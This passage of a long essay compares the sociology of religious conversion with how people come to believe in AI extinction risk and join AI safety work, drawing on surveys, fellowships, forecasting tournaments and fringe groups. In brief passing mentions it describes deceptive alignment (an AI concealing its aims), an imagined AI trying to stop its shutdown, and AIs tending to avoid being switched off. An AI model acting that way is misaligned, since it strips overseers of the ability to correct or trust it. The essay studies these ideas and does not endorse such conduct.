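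The public is the wrong comparison group because effective altruists and their friends are mostly graduates of a small number of universities. Among philosophy students at Oxford, the share who know an effective altruist could easily be 45%. The wording of the question is also a problem, because people who never got involved cannot say what was important for getting involved. In a fair study, researchers would ask everyone in a year group whether they knew a member before they had heard the arguments, then check two years later who had joined.

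More simply, university groups could immediately start recording who comes to a reading group with a friend. Most groups presumably know who signed up and who came back, so they would then have the equivalent of the missionaries' records, including the people who did not return.

### Friends who were already alike

People choose friends who resemble them. Two students who enjoy arguing about ethics may become friends, and both may later come to worry about AI. If one starts worrying first, the other will name her as a personal contact, although each might have reached the same view alone. Everton notes that religious people cluster with others like themselves, and such clusters would produce high figures for recruitment through friends even if no friend influenced another.

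Catherine's early history fits this explanation better than her later history does. She had already found the movement and read one of its main books, and she chose the group because it shared her interests. But she had come for careers and charity, and her interest in AI, which she had not shown before, came from her friends. Likeness can explain why people join the same group, but it does not explain well why they then adopt opinions they had previously resisted. Munson's pro-choice recruits are good evidence of influence for the same reason.

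Catherine's change of priorities may be common. Earlier rounds of the effective altruism survey suggest that about 60% of respondents who prioritised the long-term future had previously favoured another cause. Many of them must have joined before they were convinced about AI. The figure doesn't show whether friends, books or progress in AI changed their minds.

A good test of whether friends lead people to take up AI risk would need friendships that people had not chosen. Some universities assign first-year students to rooms more or less at random, and a few students arrive already committed. Rachel, for example, got into effective altruism through friends at high school and started a group at her university. Nobody appears to have checked whether the room-mates of such students take up AI risk more often than other first-years. If they did, similarity of taste could not be the reason.

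### Engagement that produces the contacts

The gap between 60.9% and 26.5% may also reflect reverse causation. People who take a job at a safety organisation gain colleagues who share their concerns, and they will think of those colleagues if a survey later asks what helped them get involved. Someone who has only read a few articles and given some money to charity has no such colleagues to name.

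A reader of the 2022 survey also worried that the results were circular, because the engagement scale gives attending a conference as an example of high engagement. The survey team replied that many people attend conferences without calling them important, and that in 2020 just over 45% of highly engaged respondents had never been to one of the main conferences. They added that personal contact shows a large gap even though the scale doesn't mention it. Their reply is a good answer to the complaint about wording, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that committed people make more friends in the movement.

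The question about first hearing of effective altruism helps here, because a person's first introduction can't be a result of later commitment. A contact had introduced 19.9% of the highly engaged and 15.6% of the less engaged. The difference is in the same direction but much smaller. The published percentages imply that about 54% of all respondents were highly engaged. The share was about 73% among people who called personal contact important and 38% among those who didn't, a gap of 35 points. It was about 60% among people whom a contact had introduced and 52% among everyone else, a gap of 8 points.

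The smaller figure probably understates the influence of friends. Under it, Catherine would count as someone who arrived without a personal contact, because she found 80,000 Hours through a search and her friends changed her mind only later. The larger figure is almost certainly too high. Dated life histories would narrow the range, since they show whether the friendships or the career came first. Adam made his friends before he had a job in the field, and Catherine argued with hers before she was interested in AI, so neither owed those friendships to a career in AI safety. But both had already chosen to join a group, and they met these friends because they kept going back.

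## Conversion by reading and argument

Many people who work on AI risk say that a book or an argument convinced them before they looked for others who agreed, the reverse of the order in Adam's and Catherine's stories. If this is usual, the Lofland–Stark model has the steps in the wrong order for these communities, and friends mainly influence what people do about a belief they already hold.

### Six types of conversion

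Lofland came to accept that some people convert in this order. In *Conversion motifs* (1981), Lofland and Skonovd divided conversions into six types according to what the experience is like for the convert. The types also differ in how much pressure other people apply, how long the change takes, and whether belief or participation comes first.

| Type | Social pressure | Duration | What comes first |
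|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Little or none | Medium | Belief |
| Mystical | Little or none | Short | Belief |
| Experimental | Low | Long | Participation |
| Affectional | Medium | Long | Participation |
| Revivalist | High | Short | Participation |
| Coercive | High | Long | Participation |

According to the summary in *What are they Saying about Conversion* (Shantz 2006), an intellectual convert studies a view privately for weeks or months, has a moment of illumination and then joins. A mystical convert, like St Paul on the road to Damascus, feels acted upon by an outside power. An experimental convert tries out the group's way of life from curiosity and comes to believe after getting deeply involved. In affectional conversion, the kind the 1965 model describes, people come to share their friends' opinions. Revivalist conversion happens in an excited crowd. Coercive conversion is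 rare and happens under long pressure and fear.

One of Shantz's examples shows that belief does not always lead to participation. The philosopher Antony Flew was a well-known atheist until he was 81, when he decided that research on DNA made an intelligent designer probable. He still rejected revelation and an afterlife, so he had little reason to join a church.

Conversions often fit more than one type. Köse and Loewenthal (2000), in *Conversion Motifs Among British Converts to Islam*, looked for the six types in the life stories of 70 British-born converts. The intellectual, experimental and affectional types each appeared in roughly two-thirds of the stories, so many converts must have described at least two. The mystical type appeared in about 14%, and the other two almost never. The typical convert reported both intellectual and experimental conversion, although Lofland and Skonovd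 held that belief comes before participation in intellectual conversion and after it in experimental conversion. People probably alternate, reading a little, trying a prayer and then reading more.

### Why believers claim the intellectual type

People usually encounter AI risk as an argument with premises, and the rationalist community's founding essays teach readers to change their minds only for good reasons. By that standard, a member who says "I came to believe it because my friends did" is admitting a mistake. Members therefore have a motive to credit a book for their belief and forget that a friend lent it to them. Snow and Machalek's work on how converts retell their past suggests that members would do this even without meaning to deceive anyone.

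Converts to churches also tend to credit the ideas for their conversion. In *Transformations in religious experience*, Lehtsaar (1999) asked 94 people who had recently joined churches in Tartu, Estonia, to rate 52 possible reasons from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). Liking the church's teaching averaged 1.69 and satisfying a thirst for truth 1.78, while coming because of the pastor averaged 3.47. Statements about personal contacts with members and the "lovely people there" scored between 2 and 3. Lehtsaar warned that people may have answered to make a good impression, and church members had handed out the forms.

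A believer who claims to have been persuaded by argument may still be right. Letters, essays and forum posts have dates, so a researcher could check whether someone defended the view before first meeting another believer.

### What the two accounts predict

According to the network account, people come to believe in AI risk through personal ties to believers and regular contact with them. On the argument account, reasons and evidence change people's minds, no matter who presents them. The two accounts predict different outcomes in three situations.

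| Situation | Network account | Argument account |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads about AI risk alone | May profess the belief, but won't reorganise a life around it | May believe it fully and begin to act on it alone |
| Strangers who disagree debate for weeks | Hardly move, because they have no bonds with the other side | Move closer as each side learns the other's reasons |
| AI gains striking new capabilities | People with worried friends become more worried | People who follow AI become more worried, whoever their friends are |

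The contrast isn't absolute. In *The computations underlying religious conversion*, Rigoli (2023) proposes a model in which people weigh their earlier beliefs, new evidence and what they stand to lose by accepting or rejecting a view. New evidence includes what other people report, in person or in books and broadcasts. A student who trusts an Oxford philosopher's book is relying partly on the author's standing, even though she has never met him.

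The consequences of being wrong affect how much evidence a person needs. In a simple version of the model, someone accepts a claim when its probability, multiplied by the loss from wrongly rejecting it, exceeds the probability that it is false, multiplied by the loss from wrongly accepting it. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss from wrongly accepting the claim is four times as large, the threshold is 80%. Rigoli assumes that people don't notice this influence and experience the accepted view as true.

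Applied to AI, the model implies that a researcher who has spent decades building these systems may need more evidence than a first-year student to accept that they are dangerous. It also implies that a student with a fellowship to gain may need less evidence than he should.

### Students who were given a book

Marius is one of the people whose careers Bergal describes. In his first week at university in 2015, he was handed a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human intelligence. He studied cognitive science and computer science in parallel, then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022 he started safety research on the side with a grant. The next year he paused his doctorate, joined a research training programme and concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which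 an AI conceals aims its developers would not approve of. He thought nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo, an organisation that builds them.

About seven years passed between the book and his first safety research, and no friend appears in the story during that time. This is good evidence for the argument account, because studying for years shows more commitment than saying one believes. But Bergal's summary is only one paragraph and may leave out people who encouraged him. The person who gave him the book may also have been a believer looking for recruits.

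Gabe joined the weekly dinners at Harvard soon after someone gave him *The Precipice*, so we can't separate the book's effect from the group's in his story. Personal contact clearly mattered later, when several people persuaded him to join OpenAI.

Neither story includes students who received the same books and left them unread. Ryan, another of the people Bergal asked, provides a partial comparison because he encountered the ideas twice. He read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and LessWrong in high school, but didn't expect human-level AI soon. Around 2020, while he was doing a physics doctorate and helping to run a university group, he came across the idea again through effective altruism. His main worry shifted from climate change to nuclear winter and then, after he read *The Precipice*, to AI. He now helps lead the training programme that Marius attended.

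Reading alone had not been enough for Ryan the first time, which supports the network account. But by 2020 he was older, he read a different book, and language models had improved greatly. Bergal's impression is that people who follow these ideas online often treat them as abstract until an event or programme makes changing careers seem possible. She funds such programmes, so she has an interest in believing this, but her impression fits Lofland and Stark's distinction between verbal and total converts.

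Isolated readers therefore partly support each account. Max was convinced before he met anyone in the field, and Yudkowsky chose his life's work after coming across an idea. Their cases show that personal bonds aren't necessary for belief. They are weaker evidence that people take up full-time work without such bonds, because nearly everyone in Bergal's stories had met others in the field by the time they took a job in it.

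### Strangers who debate for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict rare and distant events, ran the largest structured debate on extinction risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on AI and other threats. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and then read other teams' reasoning. The organisers offered money for both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

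*Forecasting Existential Risks*, published in 2023 by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues, reports that debate barely narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

One possible explanation was that participants had too many questions and too little time for this one. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in 2023, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on the disagreement. They read background material, questioned each other and looked for developments before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The project's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), puts the worried group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe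 caused by AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%.

In odds, the worried group's 20% is 1 to 4, and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 to 832. To reach 20%, a typical sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Few arguments are that strong, especially for people who have already heard most of them.

These results count against a simple version of the argument account. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same assumptions, and fully know each other's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing. The participants plainly didn't start from the same assumptions. The organisers found that the two groups generally understood each other's arguments and agreed on much of what would happen before 2030, but differed about the longer term and about how much evidence an extraordinary claim requires. The groups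 were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

The network account correctly predicts that strangers won't convert each other, but these projects are not a strong test of it. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the sceptics were people whom earlier arguments had not persuaded. They also stayed among their usual friends and colleagues throughout. For a better test, the organisers could have housed some sceptics with worried participants and left others to argue online.

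### Interviews and headlines

People who haven't already considered the argument seem easier to persuade. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In interviews of roughly an hour each, Gates asked when they expected very general AI and presented the main arguments for worrying about it. One argument concerned an imaginary AI that runs a company and tries to stop people from shutting it down.

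Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up question said that the single interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates had no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed, and some respondents may have wanted to please the interviewer. Google and OpenAI also released impressive new systems during those months, which may have changed respondents' beliefs. A "lasting effect" could be small, or could be a firmer conviction that the arguments are wrong.

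Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns reported the reactions of 28 machine learning researchers to a selection of eight introductions to AI risk. The researchers generally preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to the more philosophical ones that had persuaded many effective altruists. This fits Rigoli's point about social evidence, although the researchers may simply have found the technical arguments better.

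Even very short messages from strangers can raise concern. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. People worried more about present harms throughout. Because the headlines were randomly assigned, differences in friendships can't explain the result. But greater concern just after reading a headline falls far short of conversion, and many people may have forgotten the headline by the next day.

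Some experts have apparently still not encountered the argument in detail. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that AIs with very different aims would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. Learning these ideas may have caused the worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them.

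Gates's interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at a time when a researcher could easily go through a career without discussing extinction. The same interviews would probably change fewer minds now, because most researchers have had several years to hear the case and decide what they think.

### Belief after new capabilities

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Both publicly changed their minds about AI risk in 2023, though they already knew the argument for it. In Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Hinton tells Bostrom that he doesn't expect human-level AI before 2070.

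Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In other interviews he said that language models knew far more than any one person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain, which suggested that they might have a better way of learning. He also said that thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and share them almost at once, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly.

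Bengio described a similar change on his website. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or perhaps a century, but after using ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 he thought it might take only 5 to 20 years. He had long known the arguments about AI risk and had read *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the control of AI. In an August 2023 post, he wrote that researchers resist the conclusion because it makes them question the value of their work and their image of themselves as doing good, so they prefer to think about AI's benefits. He has since said that love for his children and grandson helped him overcome this resistance.

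Bengio's account fits Rigoli's model well, since a man with his career had a lot to lose by accepting the danger. In the Lofland–Stark model, ties to people outside the group hold a recruit back, but Bengio's family gave him a reason to face the argument. He later redirected his research towards AI safety and in 2025 launched LawZero, a safety non-profit. He gave the cause as much time and work as Lofland and Stark expect of a total convert, though he had not first lived with other believers.

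The two men's stories strongly support the argument account, though they had known the argument for years before it changed their plans. It did so only when new systems made one of its premises, that such machines might arrive soon, much more believable to them. They may also have influenced each other, because they had been friends and colleagues for decades. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the third winner of the same award, Yann LeCun, had worked with both of them and saw the same systems, yet continued to dismiss the danger. He thought language models were a poor route to human-level intelligence, so their success gave him less reason to change his mind.

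Surveys of AI researchers suggest that Hinton and Bengio were unusual. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers in 2022 and late 2023 when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The combined forecast moved from 2060 to 2047. But the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%, as it had been in 2016. ChatGPT and its successors convinced many researchers that powerful AI was nearer, but evidently did much less to convince them that it would be hostile or uncontrollable. That is reasonable, since a system can become more capable without providing evidence about whether its successors will have dangerous aims.

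In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and its AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their models had reached it. The sceptics therefore have more reason to revise their views about the speed of progress than they had during the debate. But when the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the results in 2025, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people's short-term forecasts had been and how likely they thought extinction was.

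New AI capabilities have affected the American public unevenly, in a way that neither account predicts well. YouGov found that concern grew among liberals but not among conservatives, although both groups could use the same chatbots. Presumably very few people in either group had a friend in an AI risk community. But liberals and conservatives follow different politicians and news sources, and may have heard quite different explanations of what the new systems meant.

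## Workshops, shared houses and full-time commitment

Most people who accept that AI could kill everyone never work on the problem. In the Lofland–Stark model, people move from professing a belief to acting on it only through intensive interaction with committed members. Miss Lee's converts had this interaction by sharing a house, whereas newcomers to AI safety mostly have it in programmes that last between a weekend and three months.

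### The settings

Retreats are the shortest of these programmes. Students spend a few days with people who work in the field, as Adam did when he met Buck Shlegeris. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on how to think more rationally. Redwood Research has run bootcamps in machine learning and in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers.

Fellowships take up more of a person's life. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or online. It gives each fellow a mentor, a research manager, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. BlueDot Impact's online courses take 25 to 40 hours in total. A MATS fellow who spends 40 hours a week with colleagues gets 480 hours of contact, at least 12 times as much, not counting time together outside work.

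Some people then stay on. Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, houses several safety organisations and independent researchers, and Gabe got to know its community through a Redwood bootcamp. Others live in group houses. Mike Blume, who was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he found the rationalist community, lived at Benton House. Brennan's interviewees remember driving lessons, first programming jobs and games there that tested how well people knew the limits of their own knowledge.

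### Max and Aric

Max had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming. At college he learned practical machine learning, and through people he met there he was invited to a small retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022. He expected to stay three days but stayed six weeks, after someone at the retreat offered him a job as a teaching assistant on Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. The job led to an internship, for which he took a semester off. By the time he graduated, a woman he had got to know as an intern had offered him a job.

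This looks very much like the step from verbal to total convert. Max had held the belief for years, and a few weeks among people who worked on AI risk changed what he did. But he also gained skills, references and an employer, much as a student who interns at a bank may end up working there. He was already studying machine learning before the retreat, so he might have reached the field anyway, but later.

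Aric found GiveWell in his late teens by searching for the most effective charities, and had helped with effective altruist projects before he attended Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk. He left persuaded that AI safety was a big deal, but less convinced that theoretical work was the right approach to it. He was probably not just absorbing the opinions of the people around him, since he became more doubtful about one of the field's own methods. Later, partly because he had acted in film and television, a woman he had taught with brought him into 80,000 Hours, where he now makes videos.

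Ryan attended the same workshop. He was already worried about AI, but he met many of his future colleagues there.

Bergal thinks programmes and events, unlike books and articles, can change people's careers without being exceptionally good. If she is right, the people participants meet probably matter more than what they are taught, as Lofland and Stark would expect.

There is much less evidence for the model's claim that outside ties have to weaken. None of the people in Bergal's stories seems to have broken with family or old friends, though her summaries are short and might not mention it. A student who spends a summer in Berkeley sees less of people at home, but the free housing and stipend suggest that the main obstacle to going is rent rather than family disapproval.

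### How many go on to jobs

MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. If that rate holds for all 446, about 357 of them do, roughly a third as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. BlueDot Impact has more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. The 80,000 Hours figure of nearly 1,000 former participants in full-time AI safety jobs is about 10% of BlueDot's alumni. Either many of the "impactful roles" are outside the field, or recent graduates have done much better than earlier ones. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* gives no rate, but reports that a record 74 people took its three-month fellowship that year and that alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind and the US Senate, among other places.

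Successful alumni are easier to find and more willing to answer questions. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. It warns that most of them were engaged and successful alumni, and that their views on what the programme did for them are only opinions.

Even a perfect count would not show how much a fellowship in AI safety influenced people's careers, because those who apply usually want to work in the field already. Comparing figures from before and after a programme helps a little. In a 2022 alignment course, the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%, according to its organisers. But some of those people presumably signed up because they were about to change careers.

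A fairer comparison would use applicants whom a programme narrowly rejected. Suppose that 80% of fellows and 70% of narrowly rejected applicants were working in the field two years later. The programme could then account for only about 10 percentage points. MATS could now make this comparison more easily, because it began reviewing all its applications centrally in summer 2026.

### Barker's workshop guests

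The sociologist Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church in Britain in the 1970s, had a count of the people who came but declined to join, which these programmes lack. Newspapers at the time commonly described its members as brainwashed. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that anxious parents heard the church's techniques were almost impossible to resist or reverse. Some paid tens of thousands of pounds or dollars for "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up the faith.

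Barker had met a member of the Unification Church with a good history degree from Cambridge, and wondered why he would give up his prospects to sell flowers in the street. She insisted on independent funding and on a full list of British members, from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Her book, *The Making of a Moonie*, came out in 1984.

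For the book, Barker tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. She found that 90% of them did not join the church, and that most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. According to a review in The Spectator (1984), 4% of the guests were still full-time members after two years.

The guests had plenty of intensive interaction. According to The Spectator, their hosts never left them alone and showered them with flattery. In Liverpool someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose.

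Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". She also didn't accept members' claim that they had chosen independently of their surroundings, and wanted to know how the person and the surroundings combined.

Defenders of the brainwashing theory replied that 4% was remarkably high for a short workshop. Only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's meetings came forward, they said, and those people went home to their jobs. This is a fair point, because Barker's figures don't rule out strong pressure on a few susceptible people. But if the same techniques fail on nine guests in ten, they can't explain on their own why the tenth joined. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, adds that psychological tests gave little support to the idea that converts were unusually weak or pathetic.

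The gap between Barker's 4% and the 80% at MATS doesn't show that MATS puts more pressure on people. MATS chooses its fellows from people who have applied to do paid, respectable work. The Unification Church took almost anyone who would come, and wanted them to give up their careers and marry strangers. The nearest equivalent to Barker's count would be a study that followed everyone who came to the first meeting of a university AI safety group.

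### The bait-and-switch charge

Whether people join freely also depends on what recruiters tell them. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that effective altruism used global poverty to attract people and then led them to AI risk. She observed the movement's online spaces for four years and analysed 4,836 texts. In her account, the same phrases meant different things to different audiences. For example, newcomers took "doing good" to mean paying for malaria nets, while core members took it to mean preventing human extinction, above all from AI.

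The Centre for Effective Altruism itself described involvement as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a small core at the bottom. Gleiberman thinks recruits moved down it in small steps, each of which seemed to follow from the last, and calls the result indoctrination.

Some of her quotations are damaging. In 2011 an organiser told a high school student that a new careers project was right to talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the other parts of effective altruism mattered to him only because they eventually got more people involved in "the actual plot". Jan Kulveit joined in 2016 and was glad to find that the core cared most about the far future. He leads a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers that grew out of CFAR. But he was uneasy that outsiders heard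 something else, and said, with some exaggeration, that it felt like a conspiracy or a church.

Gleiberman also quotes people who had no complaint. One had come for GiveWell's recommended charities, took several years to accept the case for working on existential risk, and never felt duped. The interest in AI was not secret, either. Gleiberman describes it as "hidden in plain sight", and 80,000 Hours had publicly ranked AI at or near the top of its list of problems since 2016.

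Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the charge more harshly in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024), which concludes that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors and recruits. Her evidence doesn't support this. She ends by quoting William MacAskill's 2012 remark that reducing existential risk dwarfs the relief of poverty, but leaves out his condition, which she quoted earlier, that one takes the arguments seriously. She also claims that Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wanted to keep supporting other causes only to protect the movement's image, but in the passage she quotes, he says that dropping them would break implicit promises to the outside world.

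The quotations show that several influential people preferred to lead with poverty, and that some recruits felt tricked. Organisers took the complaint seriously enough that a 2019 guide advised them to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody would feel misled. *Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?* argues that newcomers still expect an even balance between causes, then discover that most of the money and opportunities are in AI and biosecurity. The complaint doesn't cover people who apply directly to a programme with AI safety in its title.

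### Cause priorities by engagement

If Gleiberman is right, people more involved in effective altruism should care more about AI, and they do. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) asked respondents how the movement should divide its resources. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% to long-term causes, which include catastrophic risks, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. They would give 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term, compared with 45.8% among the less engaged.

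Even so, the highly engaged would spend more on people and animals alive now or in the near future than on the long term. Ballan reports that they gave 26.1% to animals, which brings their near-term total to 55.7%. That is hard to reconcile with a core that treats everything except AI as bait. However, "highly engaged" covers more than half of the respondents, so the leaders may think differently. Another measure also shows a wider gap. In the 2022 survey, according to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, 47% of the highly engaged gave their highest rating only to a long-term cause, and 13% gave it to a near-term one.

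Individual members do change their minds. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future and existential risk. That 54% is about 23% of all respondents, so fewer than one in four could have made the move from poverty to the long-term future that Gleiberman describes. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* compares the answers that the same 184 people gave in 2015 and 2017, so it doesn't rely on memory. It finds changes similar to the differences between older and newer members.

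Defenders of the movement have two other explanations for the link between engagement and concern about AI. One is self-selection, in which people who worry about AI get more involved and the unpersuaded drift away. There is evidence that the unpersuaded drift away, since disagreement over causes was the second most common reason that survey respondents in 2019 gave for people losing interest in the movement.

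The other explanation is that the evidence changed. Pedersen and Moss show that AI's average rating has climbed steadily since 2015, while language models went from curiosities to tools used by hundreds of millions of people. Earlier surveys found the rating rising among less engaged members as well as highly engaged ones, and being drawn deeper into the movement can't explain the rise among members who remained less engaged.

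Highly engaged members also rate animal welfare more highly than less engaged members do, which neither better language models nor a plan to steer people towards AI would explain. It seems more likely that involvement exposes people to arguments for unusual causes in general, or that people who enjoy such arguments are the ones who stay. The surveys can't show how much each contributes.

### Groups that did cut outside ties

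A few small groups on the edges of the rationalist community isolated their members. At Leverage Research, for example, many staff got their work, housing, therapy, friends and romantic partners from one organisation. Brennan describes a subtler method at Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. When a follower objected to something the leader had done, the leader asked several other followers what they thought. If three sided with the objector and one sided with the leader, he sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

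Most of Brennan's interviewees nevertheless blamed the groups' beliefs first and isolation second. Members took strange ideas seriously and acted on them, and had nobody nearby to tell them when they had gone wrong. Brennan also noticed that the groups spent their days differently. People in the troubled groups held tense conversations about one another's psychology that could last ten hours. Benton House residents also thought they were helping to save the world, but they spent their time on practical tasks at which they could visibly succeed or fail. CFAR worked on psychology too, but it tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

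Habryka proposed a different explanation after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors. He thinks the desire to fit in is strong enough that about nine in ten people could adopt extreme beliefs in the wrong group. In his account, trouble begins when a group respects members for meeting a demanding standard, such as doing as much good as possible. Members who find the standard too hard leave, and the rest compete harder to meet it, with the most insecure going furthest.

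The departures affect the group even if nobody who stays changes. Suppose five friends give a cause 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 hours a week, an average of 30. If the two who give least drop out, the average rises to 40, and the friend who gives 30 hours goes from typical to least committed.

On this account, a group becomes more isolated because people with good alternatives leave first, so nobody has to cut the remaining members' outside ties. Habryka gave his theory at most a 50% chance of explaining the cases he had in mind. One reader objected that rationalist ideas already contain many of the ingredients of a cult, so a bad leader only needs to add control. The reader argued that this would explain why so many of the incidents happened in the Bay Area. Habryka replied that FTX, which he considered by far the most important case, was based elsewhere and had little to do with the rationalists.

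The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists, are the most notorious of these groups and fit the model only partly. Brennan writes that they "have been linked to six violent deaths". Members tended to cut themselves off from former friends, and Brennan thinks they turned to violence because they held an obscure theory of decision-making under which one should always escalate when threatened. Brennan admits this is speculative, since the group has no former members to ask. One man, who according to Brennan allegedly murdered a witness in a case against several Zizians, seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog. If so, his commitment did not come from living among believers.

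A MATS fellow in Berkeley may also get work, housing, meals and company from one programme for 12 weeks. But the programme has an end date, the mentors come from rival companies and from government, and fellows write papers that strangers can criticise. They leave with skills that other employers want. Brennan quotes Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups, as saying that people in the same organisation can have very different experiences depending on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. An engineer at a safety organisation who rents her own flat and sees old friends at weekends can disagree with her colleagues more safely than someone who lives on small grants in a house full of fellow believers, who could lose his income, his home and most of his friends at once.

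## What counts as leaving, and how many leave

A researcher who resigns from a safety organisation, gives up her room in a group house and moves back to her home town has disaffiliated, meaning she has left a group. If she still thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, she hasn't deconverted, because she has kept the worldview.

Even disaffiliation can be hard to observe. Streib (2012), in *Deconversion*, counts people who stop taking part in all of a group's activities as disaffiliated, even if they never formally resign, because some religions, such as Islam, have no formal membership to end. The rationalist community and effective altruism also have no formal membership, so people can leave without telling anyone.

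### Barbour's four features

In *Versions of Deconversion*, Barbour studied autobiographies in which writers explained their loss of faith. He found four features that occur together in most deconversions: the writer doubts or denies that the beliefs are true; criticises the group on moral grounds, sometimes rejecting its whole way of life; suffers grief, guilt, loneliness or despair; and leaves the community.

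Three of these easily carry over to AI risk. A believer might come to doubt that trained systems will have dangerous aims, or decide that safety researchers are helping companies build the thing they fear, and then stop spending time with people who disagree.

Emotional suffering is less certain. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* describes young people who were terrified of going to hell and mourned a source of comfort. Someone who stops expecting AI to kill everyone loses a fear, which may be a relief. But she may also grieve for the years she gave to the cause, or the feeling that her work mattered more than almost anyone else's.

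Streib and his colleague Barbara Keller added a fifth feature, the loss of particular religious experiences, but they don't require every deconversion to have all five. Under this definition, cancelling a membership doesn't always count as losing faith, though it remains unclear how many features are enough. Barbour's sources may also make deconversion look more dramatic than it usually is, because people who gradually stop going to church are unlikely to write books about it.

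### Where leavers go

Between 2002 and 2005, Streib's team at Bielefeld University studied 129 people in Germany and the United States who had left religious groups, and interviewed 99 of them at length. The team sorted the 99 by where they went after leaving. The last column of the table adds an invented counterpart for AI risk.

| Type of exit | Where the person went | Number | AI risk counterpart |
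|---|---|---|---|
| Secularising | No religious belief, practice or group | 29 | Stops worrying about AI and leaves the community |
| Privatising | The same faith, practised alone | 24 | Still worries, but avoids other believers |
| Integrating | A group more at ease with society | 16 | Leaves a group house and joins a government regulator |
| Switching | A similar group | 13 | Moves from effective altruism to rationalist meetups |
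| Heretical | New beliefs, but no new group | 9 | Works out a private theory of the danger |
| Oppositional | A group more at odds with society | 8 | Quits a research institute for a protest group that wants AI stopped |

Sixty-two of the 99 interviewees joined no new group, but only 29 of those 62 gave up religion altogether. The interviewees weren't a random sample, so Streib also used a 2008 survey of the general population. About 11% of Americans had ended their childhood affiliation without joining another religion. Only about a third of these had also stopped believing in God and described themselves as neither religious nor spiritual, compared with about two-thirds in Germany. There is therefore no standard rate for estimating how many people have lost their faith from the number who have left a church.

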